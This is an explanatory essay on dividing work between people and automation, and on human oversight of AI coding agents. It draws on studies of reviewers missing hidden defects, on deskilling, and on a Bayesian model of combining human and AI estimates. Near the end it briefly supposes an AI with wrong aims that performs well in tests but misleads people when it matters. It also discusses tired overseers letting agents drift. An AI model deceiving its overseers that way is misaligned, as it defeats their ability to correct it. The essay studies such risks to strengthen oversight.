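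| | Leftover | Compensatory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and valves | Machine | Machine | Machine for five batches in six, people for the sixth |
| Logging and alarms | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Loading, start-up and diagnosis | People | People | People |
| Checking the controller | People | No clear answer | People, with regular practice at running the process |
| Net gain before any failures | 88 | 88 | About 71 |

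The temperature and valve machines save $100,000 a year in labour, so running a sixth of the batches by hand gives up about $17,000 of that. If operators have to take over once every two years on average, and a failed takeover costs $500,000, each percentage point off the chance of failure is worth 0.5 × $500,000 × 0.01, or $2,500 a year. Running those batches by hand therefore pays for itself if it cuts the chance of failure by about 7 percentage points, say from 30% to 23%.

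That seems achievable, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If hand-run batches also wasted 10 a year in spoiled product, the practice would have to cut the chance of failure by about 11 points. If operators had to take over only once in ten years, it would have to cut it by 33. But if a failed takeover cost 5,000, less than one point would be enough. Unless an accident would be very expensive, a company whose automation rarely fails has little financial reason to pay for practice, even though, on Bainbridge's account, its operators need practice most.

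Running batches by hand may also be the wrong kind of practice. If plant operators are like the airline pilots in the 2014 simulator study, an hour of handling simulated faults could help them more than an hour of holding a temperature by hand.

### What would decide between the rules

To choose between the leftover principle and complementary allocation, a company needs to know how much each kind of practice reduces failed takeovers. It can't learn this from its own records because they contain too few takeovers. If the true failure rates were 30% without practice and 23% with it, the company would need records of about 620 takeovers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one takeover every two years, that would take more than 1,200 years of operation per condition.

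Researchers could use simulated takeovers to compare crews who had spent months only monitoring, crews who had also run some batches by hand, and crews who had practised diagnosis. If running batches by hand helped and the diagnosis exercises didn't, the case for complementary allocation would be strong. If a few hours of exercises worked just as well, the company could keep the leftover division and pay for training, as defenders of the leftover principle suggest. If neither helped, the company would do better to spend the money on making takeovers rarer or failures less damaging.

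Compensatory allocation needs a different test, which is whether choosing the best performer for each task produces the best system. In Ephrath's study, adding a computer decision aid made the system worse. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

Specialists have moved somewhat beyond the Fitts list, at least in theory. Idaho National Laboratory's *Function Allocation* (2025) starts with two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory (for safety reasons, for example) and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, designers have to divide the work. This departs from the leftover principle, which includes no test of whether automation is necessary.

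That paper gives only the initial findings of a literature review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff published a fuller review six months later, covering 123 sources and excluding research on driving. Few of the sources named the Fitts list. How to keep people involved was discussed in 111 of the 123 sources, all of which favoured shifting tasks between people and machines over a fixed division. Many warned against automating everything that can be automated. One suggestion was that operators take manual control from time to time, much like the one-in-six scheme.

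Such unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers who write about keeping people involved usually believe in it already, and the reviewers mostly counted recommendations, which engineers may not follow. A 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique among practitioners.

The list still influences newer research. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved gave routine work to machines and decisions to people. The reviewers say this is because current machines can't develop and exercise judgement, which was also among the human strengths on the 1951 list. But they also say some AI now matches or exceeds people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human, so this reason for leaving decisions to people may not last. Another reason, from complementary allocation, is that people who never make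 the decisions may lose the ability to make them. This remains a concern even with better machines, as long as somebody still has to take over from them.

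## Human oversight of AI as a leftover task

Software companies now practise leftover allocation on a large scale. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

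AI agents do much of this work. An agent takes a goal, plans the steps, edits files and runs programs until it reports that the job is finished. People set the goal, approve some of the riskier steps, review the result and intervene if something goes wrong. Apart from setting the goal, these are much the same tasks that Bainbridge said automation left to plant operators.

There may be too much code to review. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now submits 4,500, reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean reading more than nine lines a minute. Much of that code may be routine and not need reading, but somebody has to decide which parts can be skipped. Using AI to write code is also spreading beyond AI companies. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

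Reviewing may be less pleasant than the work it replaces. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, warn that AI could take the tasks people enjoy and leave them checking its output. They had 800 people play a manager who assigns projects to a person or an AI system, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy the work. In the first experiment, about 3.5 points of enjoyment outweighed one point of accuracy. In the second, outweighing a point of accuracy took about 3 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and 6 when they were high. So most people consider enjoyment as well as performance when they allocate work, but give it less weight when mistakes matter more. The participants had nothing at stake, and real managers might care less about enjoyment.

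### What the law asks of overseers

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares two ways a person can oversee an AI system to a gate and a switch. At a gate, the system acts only after the person approves. With a switch, the system acts by default, and the person can stop or change what it does. An inattentive person at a gate can still click "approve" in a second, while one with a switch does nothing and the system carries on.

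Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
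- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so as of December 2026 the duties don't yet bind anyone. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list.

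Baum and Laux think the article requires a person to have a switch, along with the information, ability and authority to use it well. Building a stop button is much easier than making sure somebody will know when to press it. For systems that act too fast for a person to intervene, they suggest that people set limits in advance. For example, nobody can override a car's emergency braking in time, but a person can adjust how sensitive it is.

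### Finding hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review an AI agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. Two of the six solutions were correct, two had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a hidden defect that the checks missed. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it or question the agent before submitting the code.

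They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the mandatory checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but the reviewer has to think of that test.

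Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The participants also improved with feedback. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may be due to chance.

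Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% isn't a general rate for reviewing AI code. A third of the solutions had hidden defects, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a reliable agent. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. The experiment didn't compare AI code with code written by people, so some of the difficulty may come from code review in general.

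### Polish doctors before and after AI

If skilled reviewers catch more, it matters whether working with AI makes people less skilled. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on screen during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

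After the doctors began using AI, they still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before the doctors had AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

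The study was observational, though, and other things may have changed. The two groups contained different patients. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Unless the AI didn't help them find adenomas, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

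Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to flag something, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

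Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, records and requests for approval faster than a person can properly read them. People get tired and start approving without looking closely. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on, which makes the next review harder.

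So far this is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can push agents towards that kind of output, and people then examine it even less. An ordinary autopilot has no such loop, because it doesn't change when the pilot stops checking it.

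The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. Much of their evidence for the loss of skill comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and overseeing an agent may have different effects. Researchers could test the claim by following overseers for months and counting how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors as a remedy, so a company that did this would be collecting the evidence. They also want overseers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, take regular breaks and, as in complementary allocation, sometimes do the underlying task without AI.

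Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is only partly convincing. In the coding experiment, people did much better after one round of feedback, so they can adapt, but they probably need someone to tell them what they missed. Experience with agents hadn't made them better reviewers, perhaps because people seldom find this out in ordinary work.

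Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. They reply that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting, and that no interface can fully make up for fatigue or a lack of expertise. In the coding experiment, participants readily noticed faulty code when the automatic checks failed, so better checks would expose some hidden defects. But somebody still has to know what to check for, and if the agent writes the tests as well as the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. These limits count against the claim that tools are enough, though better tests may still be the best place to start.

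The last objection is that people won't need to oversee AI systems once developers have aligned them, meaning that the systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on human preferences would carry over the faults of tired, uncritical judges. That is a good reason to keep oversight for now. They also say that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable, but human oversight would become pointless once people's interventions did more harm than good, and agents don't have to be perfect for that to happen.

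### When a human check makes the result worse

A person who knows less than a machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Even a well-informed person may combine the machine's advice with their own judgement badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of radiologists in which AI predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances, and offers a model of how this can happen.

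Suppose an operator has to estimate how many months a pump will last. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so more precise information has smaller errors. General knowledge about pumps has precision p, the operator's own evidence has precision h, and the AI's evidence has precision a. The operator's and the AI's evidence partly overlap, since both may have used the same maintenance log, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the operator already has.

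In the model, the operator treats the AI's estimate as completely independent of their own, a mistake called correlation neglect, and so counts the maintenance log twice. The parameter λ measures only how much evidence there is to double-count.

The operator's final estimate is an average of the three sources, weighted by p, h and a. Write T for p + h + a. If the sources really were independent, the average squared error would be 1/T, and the overlap adds 2λa/T². An AI working alone has an average squared error of 1/(p + a). It therefore does better when

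1/(p + a) < 1/T + 2λa/T².

Multiplying both sides by T²(p + a) and using the fact that T − (p + a) = h gives

2λa(p + a) > h(p + h + a).

If p and h are both 1 and λ is 0.5, this simplifies to a² > 2, so the AI does better alone once its precision exceeds about 1.41. The example makes sense only up to a = 2, where the AI has all of the operator's evidence. These are the average squared errors at three levels of AI precision:

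| AI's precision | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator who double-counts | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

An operator who combined the estimates correctly would never do worse than the AI, so the model gives a reason to train operators or redesign the display, as well as to remove operators. It also shows that a weak AI can make an operator less accurate than they would be alone. If λ were 0.75, this would happen whenever the AI's precision was below 1.

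The condition is easier to interpret in terms of s, the share of the operator's evidence that the AI also has, which equals λa/h. The inequality becomes 2s(p + a) > p + h + a, which can't hold if s is half or less. In this model, then, even an operator who double-counts will improve on a very precise AI if the AI lacks at least half of the operator's evidence. An operator who has inspected the pump may meet that condition, but one who has only read the AI's summary won't.

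The model leaves out some of the main reasons for human oversight. It assumes that the AI's errors are random and centred on the truth, so it can't represent an AI with the wrong aims, which might be accurate in tests and then mislead people when it mattered. It also omits accountability, such as a patient's right to have somebody answer for a decision. The operator in the model adjusts every estimate, while a real overseer could let most decisions stand and intervene only when something looked badly wrong.

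The operator's precision, h, is also assumed to be fixed. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, h falls as people spend longer overseeing, which makes it easier for the AI to do better alone than with an overseer. A company that let its overseers' skills fade could then point to their poor performance as a reason to remove them.

### The remainder moves

The tasks left to people can also change, because machines can take over parts of the oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. They also mention "guardian agents", which would watch how a person and an agent work together and alert the person when oversight is slipping. Fitts's group similarly proposed in 1951 that machines should monitor people.

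If such tools work well, they will support the claim of some defenders of the leftover principle that more automation can fix an awkward set of leftover tasks. But somebody still has to notice when a guardian agent fails.

Deciding what to check may be harder to hand over. The program that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks, so somebody had to think about what the program was for to notice the mistake. A better agent might catch that mistake by itself, which would leave people with broader questions, such as whether the company should build the program.

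Feedback on those questions is slow. A bad decision about what to build may take years to show, whereas testing a refund immediately reveals a wrong total. Developers therefore have fewer clear answers to train a model on.

People have the same difficulty and have traditionally dealt with it by doing the work themselves and seeing what happens. If agents take over the small tasks that junior programmers would have learned from, fewer people may develop that judgement. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents for a task may never gain the basic skills needed to become experts at it. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. An AI company might therefore have to keep some of those tasks for people, even when an agent could do them more cheaply.
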